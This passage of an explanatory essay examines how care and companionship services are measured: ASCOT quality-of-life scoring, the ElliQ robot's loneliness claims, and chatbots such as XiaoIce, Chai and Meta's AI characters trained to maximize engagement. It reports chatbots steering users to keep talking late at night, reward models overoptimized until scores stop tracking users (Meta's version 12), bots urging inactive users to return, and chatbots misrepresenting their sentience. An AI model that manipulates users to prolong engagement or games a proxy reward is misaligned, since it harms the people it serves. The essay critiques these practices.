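Other parts of the rating still relied on nursing homes' own reports, which could be inaccurate. A Florida Atlantic University study of more than 1,200 California homes over the first five years of the star ratings found little correlation between self-reported results and health inspectors' findings, according to HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*. Even a perfect payroll record shows only that a nurse was in the building, so finding out whether residents are better off requires asking about their lives.

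### ASCOT and gain over no service

Researchers at the University of Kent and colleagues elsewhere developed the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) to measure what they call social care-related quality of life, meaning the parts of a person's life that care services are supposed to improve. Ann Netten and colleagues describe how they built the current version in *Outcomes of social care for adults* (2012).

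The toolkit covers eight domains: personal cleanliness and comfort, food and drink, safety, a clean and comfortable home, social participation, occupation, control over daily life, and dignity. Occupation means spending time on things the person values or enjoys, whether or not they are work. Dignity concerns whether the way people are helped makes them feel better or worse about themselves. Several of these domains cover the part of Raymond's mornings that is missing from the visit log.

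Each ASCOT domain has four possible answers, which correspond to the ideal state, no needs, some needs and high needs. For social participation, the answers are having as much contact as one wants with people one likes, having adequate contact, having some contact but not enough, and having little contact and feeling isolated.

Netten and colleagues asked people which steps mattered most, because a simple point scale would treat every step as equally important. Members of the public and 458 users of equipment services looked at descriptions of a person's situation and picked the best and worst features, a method called best-worst scaling. In a second exercise, people chose between a longer life in a poor state and a shorter one in the ideal state. These choices fixed the scale so that 1 is the ideal state and 0 is a state people consider as bad as being dead.

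The table gives the published English weights, with Raymond's answers on the right. He describes his life first as it is now, then as he thinks it would be without the morning visits.

| Domain | Ideal | No needs | Some needs | High needs | Raymond now | Without visits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Control over daily life | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.919 | 0.541 |
| Personal cleanliness | 0.911 | 0.789 | 0.265 | 0.195 | 0.911 | 0.265 |
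| Food and drink | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.294 | 0.184 | 0.775 | 0.294 |
| Safety | 0.880 | 0.452 | 0.298 | 0.114 | 0.452 | 0.298 |
| Social participation | 0.873 | 0.748 | 0.497 | 0.241 | 0.497 | 0.241 |
| Occupation | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.567 | 0.170 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| Clean, comfortable home | 0.863 | 0.780 | 0.374 | 0.288 | 0.780 | 0.374 |
| Dignity | 0.847 | 0.637 | 0.295 | 0.263 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| **Total** | | | | | **5.538** | **3.217** |

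Dignity stays the same in both columns because nobody can say how the help makes them feel in a life without help. The formula for converting a total into a quality-of-life score is

quality of life = 0.203 × total − 0.466.

Eight ideal answers give 1.00 and eight of the worst give −0.17. Raymond's current score is 0.203 × 5.538 − 0.466 = 0.66. His expected score without the visits is 0.203 × 3.217 − 0.466 = 0.19. The difference is the gain over no service:

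gain = current − expected = 0.66 − 0.19 = 0.47.

Raymond's current score alone would make the service look mediocre, because he still doesn't see enough people or have enough to do. He would probably score lower than a healthy neighbor who gets no care. The gain measures how much worse his life would be without the aide. An agency could raise its average current score by turning away its frailest clients, as some Uber drivers turned away difficult passengers, but frail people often have the most to gain from care.

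The weights also show how a shorter visit could affect Raymond's score. Suppose the agency cuts his visits to 25 minutes, and the aide still completes every task by hurrying and not talking. The visit log lists the same completed tasks as before, and the cost per visit falls. But Raymond now says that he feels isolated, which lowers his score by 0.05, and that the way he gets help undermines how he feels about himself, which lowers it by another 0.07. His gain falls by about a quarter, from 0.47 to 0.35.

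### Imagining life without the service

The expected score is the weakest part of the method because it depends on Raymond imagining how he would cope without the visits. He may remember how he managed before they began and forget that he is three years older and frailer. He may also exaggerate how badly he would cope if he suspects that the council or agency could use his answers to cut his hours. He is asked to assume that no other help would step in, but his daughter might well start coming every morning. The gain would then overstate what the service adds for Raymond, though his daughter would have to provide the care instead.

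ASCOT's designers have tried to make the question easier. The self-completed version described in the University of Kent's *ASCOT SCT4 Guidance v2.1* (2026) measures current quality of life. To measure the gain from a service, an interviewer asks the client about each domain as it is now and as they imagine it would be without the service. "Would you get enough to eat?" is easier to answer than "How much does this service improve your life?" Netten and colleagues report good evidence that the current, expected and gain scales are valid, though a scale can correlate with other measures as expected and still give scores that are too high for everyone.

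Asking people to imagine life without a service also has a practical purpose. The University of Kent's *ASCOT INT4 Guidance v2.1* (2026) presents the interview as a way to estimate a service's effect without a randomized trial or before-and-after measurements. It would be wrong to withhold Raymond's breakfast for two months to measure the effect. A before-and-after comparison would also be misleading because many clients are declining. A service that keeps a person's life steady while their health gets worse may help them a great deal without changing their score.

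Economists have tried to avoid the imagined scenario by using data on actual users. *Unpacking the care related quality of life effect of England's publicly funded adult social care* (2024) analyzes survey results from English local authorities from 2014/15 to 2019/20, with an outcome built from ASCOT's domains. The survey covers people who already receive long-term support, so researchers have to infer the effect of care from differences between places and years, and those places may differ in other ways. The two methods have different weaknesses, so an estimate is more believable when both support it.

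Some clients, especially people with advanced dementia, can't answer hypothetical questions. For care homes, PSSRU's *ASCOT* guidance includes a separate instrument that draws on observation. An observer can see whether a resident is clean and occupied but has to guess how much control she feels she has.

### ElliQ in New York

ElliQ is a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It looks like a small lamp with a swiveling head and sits next to a touch screen. Unlike a smart speaker, it starts conversations itself. It may greet someone entering the room, ask how they slept, suggest stretching or remind them to take their pills. In May 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging announced that it would give more than 800 of the robots to older residents. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) put the cost at $1.4 million over two years.

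Case managers chose the recipients by asking questions such as how often they felt that no one really knew them well, and excluded people with dementia. Florida, Michigan and Washington have also provided ElliQ to some older people, but as of 2024 only New York offered it statewide (The Star, *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?*, 2024). The New York program was still running in August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Forget Gen Z*, 2026). People who buy the service themselves pay a $250 initiation fee and at least $40 a month.

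In August 2023, the state agency reported that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, for 23 minutes a day, and that it had reduced loneliness by 95%. The agency's director, Greg Olsen, said "The data speaks for itself," according to the Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of 'empathetic' robots in care of elderly*.

The reported 30 interactions in 23 minutes average about 46 seconds each. That is long enough for a greeting or a reminder, which some people may like, but it isn't much of a conversation. The agency classed more than 75% of interactions as related to social, physical or mental well-being, categories broad enough to cover almost anything ElliQ does. WAMC reported a slightly higher average of 37 interactions a day, over half of them purely for companionship. Because the robot starts many of the exchanges, its developers can raise the count by making it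 start them more often.

Intuition Robotics has treated ElliQ's usage figures as evidence of trust as well as a record of use. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), the fullest account of the robot, says that trust between user and robot "can be classified through frequency, variety, consistency and conversational depth." People may well talk more to a robot they trust, but they may also talk more because they are bored or because it keeps asking them questions.

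### Where the 95% comes from

WAMC reported Olsen as saying that the program had reduced loneliness by 95%, whereas Fortune (2023) reported that 95% of users had noticed a reduction. These are different claims. If 95 of 100 people go from 50 to 48 on a loneliness scale and the other five stay at 50, then 95% have become less lonely, but average loneliness has fallen by less than 4%. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) asked what the 95% reduction meant "exactly" and answered with the number of daily interactions.

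Broadbent and colleagues trace the New York figure to 107 people who had ElliQ for at least 30 days. The Altamont Enterprise said the state's report covered 800 users, but Fortune found that the agency had placed only a little over 300 of its 834 robots by late September 2023.

The company's own survey covered more programs, 15 across the United States and Canada. Of the 278 users who received the seven-question survey, 173 (62%) answered. *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the company's blog, reported that ElliQ had reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents. The journal article gives the same survey counts but reports that 80% agreed or strongly agreed that having the robot around made them less lonely. The blog may have also counted a milder answer. The article's quality-of-life figure rises from 74% to 90% when it includes people who said "somewhat better," so a different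 cutoff could account for most of the gap between 80% and 95.9% in the loneliness figures, although neither publication explains it.

Eighty percent of 173 is about 138 people. If none of the 105 people who didn't answer felt less lonely, the share among all 278 who received the survey would be 50%. If all of them did, it would be 87%. The true figure is probably in between, but the missing answers are unlikely to resemble the rest, because Broadbent and colleagues found that people who responded had used the robot on more days. Nobody received the survey before 30 days of use, so the 278 don't include people who gave up in the first month. The New York sample has the same gap, so both results leave out early returns, which are one of the clearest signs that a companion hasn't worked for someone.

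ElliQ also delivered the survey, which asked users, among other things, whether they felt less lonely with the robot around. According to the article, the alternatives seemed too complex for users, and the 30-day wait gave companionship time to develop. But someone who has begun to think of ElliQ as a friend may find it hard to tell the robot that it doesn't help, just as a kind client rounds up a freelancer's rating. In a company video that the Altamont Enterprise describes, a user thanks ElliQ for being her friend, and the robot thanks her in return.

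None of these surveys had a comparison group, so some of the improvement could have happened anyway. Case managers look for people who are lonely at the time, and some of them would have felt better a few months later as grief eased or an illness passed. *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024) says that the study used "randomized controls," but the journal article reports no control group and calls for randomized trials. In Demaitre's interview, Elizabeth Broadbent, the journal article's lead author, said Intuition Robotics had primarily run the study itself. The company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, is a co-author.

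Researchers planned a trial at Baycrest, a Toronto care organization, and a partner in San Francisco, in which people aged 70 or over who lived alone would get ElliQ either right away or after an eight-week wait. Baycrest's registry entry, *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, lists a planned enrollment of 100 participants and an actual enrollment of 54. It marks the trial as completed but gives no results. A trial of 54 people would probably miss a modest effect, but its results would still be better evidence of the robot's effect than the 95% figure.

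A newer independent study at the University of Texas Medical Branch is recruiting people aged 65 and older to use ElliQ at home for about eight weeks. The program behind it is state-funded. *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (Sealy Center on Aging, 2026), which announces the study, quotes lead investigator Melissa Morrow as saying that if ElliQ doesn't fit into someone's life, "that is a finding too." This corrects one of the main faults of the earlier surveys, which included only people who kept using the robot. However, the announcement doesn't mention a comparison group, so the study seems better suited to explaining why people use or abandon ElliQ than to measuring how much it reduces their loneliness. The announcement also repeats the company's claim that 95% of participants reported less loneliness.

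### What ASCOT would add

Two users in WAMC's report show why interaction counts need to be read alongside other measures. Rosemary Uzzo, who already had an active life, found a Facebook group of other ElliQ owners and looked forward to organizing gatherings. Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and dislikes her surroundings, skipped bingo night to talk to the robot. She said she loved ElliQ and liked it more than the people she played with. Both women could have recorded 37 interactions that day. An evaluation that included social participation could distinguish between them and track whether Lipham went back to bingo.

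Lipham may have had a better evening with ElliQ than she would have had at bingo, so an evaluator should be slow to call her choice a failure. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at Northwell Health, worries that a substitute for human company could harm the social lives of extremely lonely people. Evaluators could find out whether it does by interviewing users repeatedly, since a single evening is too little to judge by.

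An ASCOT-style interview would also pick up losses of control that the company's survey has no obvious place for. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that ElliQ surprised or annoyed some people by starting conversations. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such behavior intrusive or patronizing, or felt that it threatened their independence.

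Suppose Raymond gets an ElliQ as well as his morning visits. It gives him games and music, so his answer for occupation improves from some needs to no needs, which adds 0.07 to his score. But it also interrupts his radio programs and reminds him to drink water when he doesn't want to, so his answer for control falls from no needs to some needs, which subtracts 0.08. He might use the robot 30 times a day and be no better off. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old user, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he sometimes tells his ElliQ to leave him alone for a while. If Raymond learned to do the same, he could keep the gain in occupation without the drop in control.

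ASCOT would need some adaptation for this purpose. Its social question is about contact with people, so Raymond could feel less lonely with ElliQ and still correctly give the same answer as before. Another user might count the robot as a person and answer differently. An evaluator would therefore want to add a loneliness scale and ask separately about human contact and time with the robot. *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (Skuler, 2022) describes a survey in which Skuler's company had already used the established UCLA loneliness scale with 40 users who chose to take part.

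Comparing life with and without ElliQ is the right way to find out whether the robot helps, but a state with $1.4 million to spend also needs to know whether something else would help more. According to Fortune, New York's agency already used friendly visitors, phone calls, senior centers and robotic pets to reduce isolation. A robot could help more than no service and still be a worse purchase than weekly visits from a volunteer.

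Unlike the benefit of Raymond's breakfast, ElliQ's benefit can be estimated without relying entirely on imagining life without it. The robot was an extra service, and the agency took well over a year to place the first 300. The agency could have signed up willing clients, chosen at random who got a robot first, and had someone phone everyone after three months, including those still waiting and those who had returned the robot.

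## Chai: conversation length as a training target

Intuition Robotics counted ElliQ's interactions and treated a high count as a sign of trust. Other companies have built chatbots specifically to raise such a count. Microsoft did this with XiaoIce, an "empathetic" chatbot launched in China in 2014. The maker of the companion app Chai later trained a model to pick the replies most likely to keep people talking.

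### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft gave XiaoIce the persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl and wanted users to form lasting emotional connections with it. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured its success in conversation turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges before a session ends. The first version averaged 5, and the version released in August 2016 averaged 23. The average was still 23 in July 2018.

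Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in Microsoft's user study, and Zhou and colleagues present XiaoIce's higher figure as an achievement. But people often stop talking because they have settled something. If Denise's sister answers the phone and they arrange lunch in 9 turns, Denise may be better off than after 23 turns with a chatbot.

The goal of longer conversations affected individual replies. Candidate replies in the training data were graded 0, 1 or 2, depending partly on whether they were likely to end the conversation, keep it going or drive it forward. For a user with a stomach ache, asking about hot water received a 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" received a 2. Another component, the topic manager, changed the subject when the user seemed bored. In one example, XiaoIce recommends a good night's sleep, the user agrees to go to bed, and XiaoIce then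 brings up a favorite singer and ends up sending a song. The topic manager added 0.5 turns per session in a one-month A/B test.

Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could inflate the measure. A chatbot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may prolong a session, but few people will want to talk to it again. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged the measure over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users. This protects against tricks that annoy people, but not against those they enjoy or give in to, such as a song at bedtime.

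Turns per session could also fail to reflect what kept people coming back. When Microsoft tested a new empathy module on the social network Weibo, turns per session did not change significantly, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, though some of that growth may have had other causes. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that designers of information systems use turns per session to gauge short-term engagement and sessions per user to gauge long-term engagement.

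XiaoIce's longest text session lasted 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, or about one turn every 15 seconds. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) cites such sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value in users' daily lives.

### How Chai labeled its replies

On Chai, people talk with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company behind the app, Chai Research, trained its chatbots for engagement. They use four measures:

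mean conversation length = user messages / conversations

retry rate = replies the user regenerated at least once / all replies

star rate = rated replies with at least S stars / all rated replies

day-30 retention = new users active on day 30 / all new users

Chai Research calls day-30 retention its "north star." Because retention takes a month to measure and a bad model could put off new users in the meantime, the company uses mean conversation length as a proxy.

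Of the 531,044 conversations on October 25, 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few conversations that long can greatly change the average length, so Irvine and colleagues left out all those with more than 100 messages. This made the measure steadier, but it also excluded the conversations most likely to have kept a user up all night. It also means that a conversation that grows from 95 messages to 105 drops out of the average and can lower it.

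To train a reward model, Chai needed examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to grade them would have been slow and expensive, so the company took labels from users' behavior. If a conversation has n replies, the label for reply number i is

1 (engaging) if i ≤ n − K

0 (not engaging) if i > n − K,

where K is the number of final replies that take the blame for the conversation ending.

Suppose Denise is lying awake over a letter from her ex-husband's lawyer and opens Chai at 11 p.m. The first four replies ask about the letter and let her complain. The fifth points out that she doesn't have to answer until Friday, which calms her down. The sixth wishes her good night, and she goes to sleep. With K = 2, the first four replies get a 1 and the last two a 0, so the reply that helped her most counts as a failure. If the chatbot had speculated about the lawyer's plans and kept her up for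 40 replies, 38 of them would have counted as successes.

This labeling error is systematic, so it does more harm than a few stray wrong labels among millions would. A reply that bores Denise into leaving gets the same label as one that lets her sleep, and collecting more conversations doesn't help distinguish the two. Long conversations also carry more weight because every reply becomes its own training example. One conversation with 5,000 messages can supply as many examples as 500 conversations with ten messages each.

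Chai also used two other kinds of label: whether the user regenerated a reply (a retry), which counted as bad, and the ratings of one to four stars that users sometimes gave. According to Chai Research, users made about 14 million retries, ended 6 million conversations and gave 700,000 star ratings a day. The company lists the end of a conversation as a sign of a bad response, along with retries and edits.

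The reward model was a small language model that read the recent conversation and a possible next reply, then estimated

P(label = 1 | reply, conversation so far).

The chatbot, a larger model trained further on novels, wrote several possible replies, usually four, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N sampling. If Denise writes that she feels better, and the chatbot drafts a good-night message that scores 0.41, two general remarks that score 0.48 and 0.60, and a question about her ex-husband that scores 0.77, the app shows her the question.

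Like Chai, Meta has used engagement measures for its AI characters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) suggests that developers could reward replies when users then continue the conversation or come back the next day.

### Longer conversations and returning users

Irvine and colleagues tested three reward models for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users. A fourth group used the chatbot without a reward model. The table shows the change relative to the fourth group.

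| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% increase would bring that to about 13.

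The model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, by 12.1%. The model rewarded for replies that users didn't retry barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by 24.7%. The third model raised it by 30.3%. The margins of error are about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could be chance, but the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is less likely to be. Retry rates were almost the same for all three models, so they couldn't have predicted the retention ranking either.

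Chai normally ran the month-long retention test only on models that beat the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, a model that made conversations just 3.6% longer would probably never have reached the retention test, even though it was much better at bringing people back.

One possible explanation is that a model rewarded for continuation favors hooks that prolong a conversation without making users want to return. A retry may be a clearer sign that the user disliked something. The experiment can't confirm this, because it recorded only what people did, not how they felt.

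The paper's abstract reports that the method increased conversation length by up to 70%, "which translates to" an increase in retention of more than 30%. But those numbers come from different tests, since the model that raised retention by 30.3% made conversations only 16.8% longer. The largest increase in length reported in the body of the paper is 54.3%, for a different chatbot combined with a reward model. Outside the abstract, 70% appears only at the top of the scale on a chart comparing settings, so it may come from a test in which the reward model chose among 16 replies, which would have cost four times as much to run as Chai's usual four. The paper also has a placeholder, "X%", where the gain from using K = 2 should be.

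Star ratings were heavily skewed toward the top, as they are in ride-hailing. Users gave four stars, the top score, to 84.3% of the replies they rated, and one star to only 1.6%. A reward model trained to predict four stars changed conversation length by +1.24 ± 2.47%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars increased it by 8.70% and 9.81%, respectively. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking out four-star ones.

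That conclusion holds for conversation length, but Irvine and colleagues report no retention results for the models trained on star ratings. Rewarding "no retry" also looked unpromising when judged by length, so the top rating may have been a better label than this test suggests.

### From choosing replies to training on them

Chai has since moved to stronger methods with much the same target. In a June 2025 press release (PRUnderground, 2025), the company listed best-of-N sampling alongside training methods such as DPO and GRPO, and credited them with more engaging conversations and higher day-30 retention. DPO trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. GRPO generates several chatbot replies to the same message, scores them, and adjusts the chatbot toward those that score above the group's average.

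Best-of-N can only choose among replies the chatbot would have written anyway, so it might still pick Denise's good-night message if the other three drafts are poor. Training, however, changes what the chatbot writes, so if the reward still favors continuing the conversation, the chatbot may eventually stop writing good-night messages at all.

Chai also moved to larger models. The chatbot in the 2023 experiments had 6 billion parameters. A 2025 press release, Observer-Reporter's *CHAI*, announced a model with 32 billion, trained for social interaction and meant to boost engagement. By November 2026, Chai Research was reporting reinforcement learning with ten times as much computing power on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

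Chai also boasted in the June 2025 release that its users spent 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's users did, in 30% more sessions. By those figures, the average Chai session was about 2.3 times as long. This is weak evidence about which product is better, because someone who asks ChatGPT how long to boil an egg wants a short session.

Other business decisions can distort the labels. Observer-Reporter's *Social AI Startup CHAI Beats 2025 Forecasts, Hits $30M ARR Early* (2025) describes A/B tests of how often to show ads when users regenerate a reply. If regenerating a reply brings up an ad, people will put up with more mediocre replies. The retry rate then falls even though the chatbot is no better, and a reward model trained on retries learns from replies that users only tolerated.

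Chai Research's *Applied Research* page says that only better AI raises "metrics such as monetization and engagement." The company's annual revenue has grown to more than $100 million with a team of around 15, according to its press release *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026).

### Does coming back show that people benefit?

Chai would probably reject loneliness as the right test of its product, because it presents the product as entertainment, which isn't usually judged by its effect on mental health. Chai Research's home page describes language models "optimized for entertainment," and the App Store lists the *CHAI* app under Entertainment. The company says people come for storytelling and role-play as well as conversation. Irvine and colleagues argue that the inherent goal of a social chatbot is to be engaging and entertaining, and that people who enjoy talking to one will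 talk longer and come back.

On this view, users are adults who can decide how to spend an evening, and their behavior is better evidence of what they want than a researcher's opinion. This kind of argument relies on what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they choose. It has merit because few people would open an app every day for a month out of politeness, whereas an ElliQ user might tell the robot it helps just to be polite. Tricks that work for only one evening also score poorly on retention. For someone who spends half an hour a night writing an adventure story with a Chai character, retention may be a fairly good measure.

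Conversation length works less well as a training target when people want different things at different times. Suppose that at 9 p.m. a user wants to be asleep by 11, but when 11 comes she wants one more reply. Conversation length reflects only the later preference. If she comes back on day 30, her return doesn't show whether she is glad to use the app or has failed to cut down.

Zhou and colleagues, who developed XiaoIce, warned that users might become addicted to its "perfect" personality, and they set a 30-minute timeout that forced people to take short breaks during very long conversations. They also said XiaoIce could suggest going to bed if someone tried to start a long conversation at 2 a.m. These safeguards make sense only if longer conversations are sometimes bad for users, yet the developers kept average conversation length as their measure of success.

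Chai's bots may message offline users to ask them to return and chat, according to *Chai AI*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Other companion apps try to delay users who say goodbye. In both cases, the company influences the choice it then counts as evidence of what the user prefers.

Some things associated with longer conversations are plainly not benefits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed chats from people caught up in such spirals. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These were unusual users, and the study doesn't show that the messages caused the extra length. On Chai, a declaration of love may also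 be part of a story the user knows is fiction. Even so, a reward model trained on continuation could learn to score such declarations highly for Denise too.

The assumption that users are adults is also doubtful. Thousands of children used Talkie, a rival app, despite its 18+ rating in both major app stores, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Company documents reportedly showed that users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart averaged more than 70 minutes a day. Talkie's case doesn't establish how many of Chai's users are children, but it shows that an age rating doesn't guarantee that users are adults.

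The largest gap is that Irvine and colleagues report how many people came back, but no measure of how those people fared, such as whether they slept worse, felt less lonely or even considered the time well spent. In the 2026 press release, Chai said it wanted to "delight" its customers and protect their "long-term wellbeing." The release describes moderation, more human oversight and staff who try to break the safety system, but gives no measure of well-being. This safety work may prevent serious harm, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary user is better off.

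Chai could use the kind of experiment it already runs to test whether the model that brings more people back also leaves them feeling better. Its retention tests put at least 10,000 new users in each group. The company could ask a random sample from each group, including people who had stopped using the app, whether they were glad they had spent the previous evening as they did, and give them a short loneliness questionnaire after 30 days. With 1,000 answers per group, Chai would have about an 80% chance of detecting a small difference, one-eighth of a standard deviation. People who had quit would be harder to reach, and the test wouldn't measure how much either model helps compared with no service.

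Chai could improve the labels sooner by not counting the end of a conversation as a failure when the user has said good night or mentioned feeling better. Denise's fifth and sixth replies would then no longer train the chatbot to keep her awake.

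## Meta's AI characters: training on engagement and user reactions

Chai Research took its training labels from what users did, such as leaving a conversation. Meta pursued a similar goal more carefully. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions, testing the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and releasing the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025.

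The team's stated aim was to raise engagement. Training needs a score for each reply within moments, but engagement can be measured only after people have used the product for days, so the team trained reward models to estimate which replies would raise it. The reward models are therefore a proxy for engagement, which is itself a proxy for whatever good the characters do.

### The training cycle

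Each cycle begins with conversations from the version in use. The team removes those that fail privacy and safety checks, drops near-duplicates, and adjusts the mix so that, for example, at least 10% of the sample is opening turns and no single character supplies more than 3%.

Annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and rank the replies by how engaging they are. In a second format, they chat with the character themselves and judge each turn. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.

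Suppose an annotator gets Denise's conversation about her sister. One reply asks what Denise had wanted to tell her sister, and the other suggests trying again on Sunday, when her sister is off work. The annotator has to decide which reply is more engaging, which is a different question from which would do Denise more good. Denise isn't there to answer either question.

Annotators can disagree even about which reply is more engaging. When three annotators judged the same pairs of replies, reward models trained on their choices matched a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time. On pairs where all three agreed, the models matched their choice 71% to 73% of the time.

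The main reward model, called the preference model, gives each reply a score. The difference between two scores becomes a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If the question about Denise's sister scores 2.0 and the suggestion scores 1.2, the model estimates a 69% chance that an annotator would pick the question.

Smaller reward models predict what users do. The team tried five signals: whether the user writes again within ten minutes, gives a heart, gives a thumbs-up, gives a thumbs-down, or sends written feedback. The first signal is close to Chai's label for an engaging reply.

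The team then fine-tunes the chatbot to imitate good examples. A model writes several replies to a real message, and the team adds the highest-scoring one to the training set if its score exceeds a threshold. The team also adds safety examples and fixes for known faults, then uses direct preference optimization (DPO) for urgent fixes to safety and style.

The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes replies, the preference model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot toward replies that score higher. The team first used a version of DPO and later switched to a variant of GRPO. Training works best on conversations with the latest model. In one A/B test, using messages sent to that model rather than to older ones raised one measure of engagement by 10.6%. Each training example is a fixed conversation in which the chatbot writes only the final reply,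 so the score doesn't depend on what happens to the user afterward.

Candidate models that do well on stored conversations go to a live A/B test. The team typically sends 10% of traffic to the new model, keeps another 10% on the current one, and compares them for seven days.

### Engagement breadth and depth

The A/B tests use two measures. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active:

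breadth = (1 / number of users) × sum over users of (active days / days in the test).

Depth is the average amount of activity among people who were active at all:

depth = total activity of all users / number of users with any activity.

Nie and colleagues don't say exactly what counts as activity, but an appendix gives the total number of messages a user sends as an example. For both measures, they report the lift, which is the percentage difference between the groups:

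lift = 100 × (new model / current model − 1).

Suppose a test has four people in each group, and the groups match except for the newcomer. With the current model, she sends ten messages on one day. With the new model, she reads the character's greeting, doesn't like it and never writes back.

| | Active days, current | Messages, current | Active days, new | Messages, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
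| Heavy user | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Regular user | 3 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Newcomer | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Breadth falls from 11/28 to 10/28, a lift of −9%. Depth rises from 180/3 = 60 messages to 170/2 = 85, a lift of +42%, although nobody sent more messages than before. It rises because the new model drove away someone who wrote little. Conversely, a model that wins over hesitant newcomers may lower depth. Random assignment makes the two whole groups comparable, but depth counts only active people, and the model can affect who is active. It therefore makes sense to read depth only alongside breadth, as the team did.

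### What the eight releases achieved

The table shows the lifts for the versions released after launch, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The last two columns show how often the preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's to the same message, so 50% means no difference. User traffic comes from real users, and internal traffic comes from staff and contractors who test the characters.

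| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
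| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, and in four of those, both gains were clearly larger than chance would explain. Version 8 raised depth but lowered breadth slightly, while version 12 raised breadth but lowered depth. The paper's headline claim that seven of the eight versions showed gains is therefore true of each measure taken separately. The largest gains it reports, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from versions 14 and 13 respectively.

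These are still large effects for a product of this size. Multiplied together, the eight results would come to about 20% more breadth and 75% more depth. But each test lasted only a week, so some of each increase may come from novelty. Chai, by comparison, waited 30 days to measure retention. Nie and colleagues also say that the growth in engagement over the period wasn't entirely due to new models.

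Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version and accounted for roughly all of version 9's gain. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures unprompted, and the team considers this the main reason for that version's higher engagement. Users may enjoy getting a picture and may come back because of it, but that is different from feeling understood.

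### Version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest preference model score yet on user traffic. Its replies beat version 11's in 70.7% of comparisons, whereas most successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic, they won only 43.7%. The A/B test was consistent with the lower score. Breadth barely changed, at +0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to −0.2%.

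Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot toward replies unlike those the annotators had judged, and the preference model's scores for such replies were little more than guesses. This is the extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

Other results in the paper make the failure less surprising. A preference model trained on data up to late September 2024 picked the annotators' favorite in live chats from the mid-November batch only 50% of the time, no better than chance. On stored conversations from the same batch, it was right 56% of the time. The chatbot, its users and the product had all been changing, and reward models go out of date quickly.

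The team had a second preference model partly to catch errors of this kind. It compares two replies directly instead of scoring each one separately. This model also favored version 12, in 66.8% of comparisons on user traffic, but two models trained on similar data can easily make the same errors.

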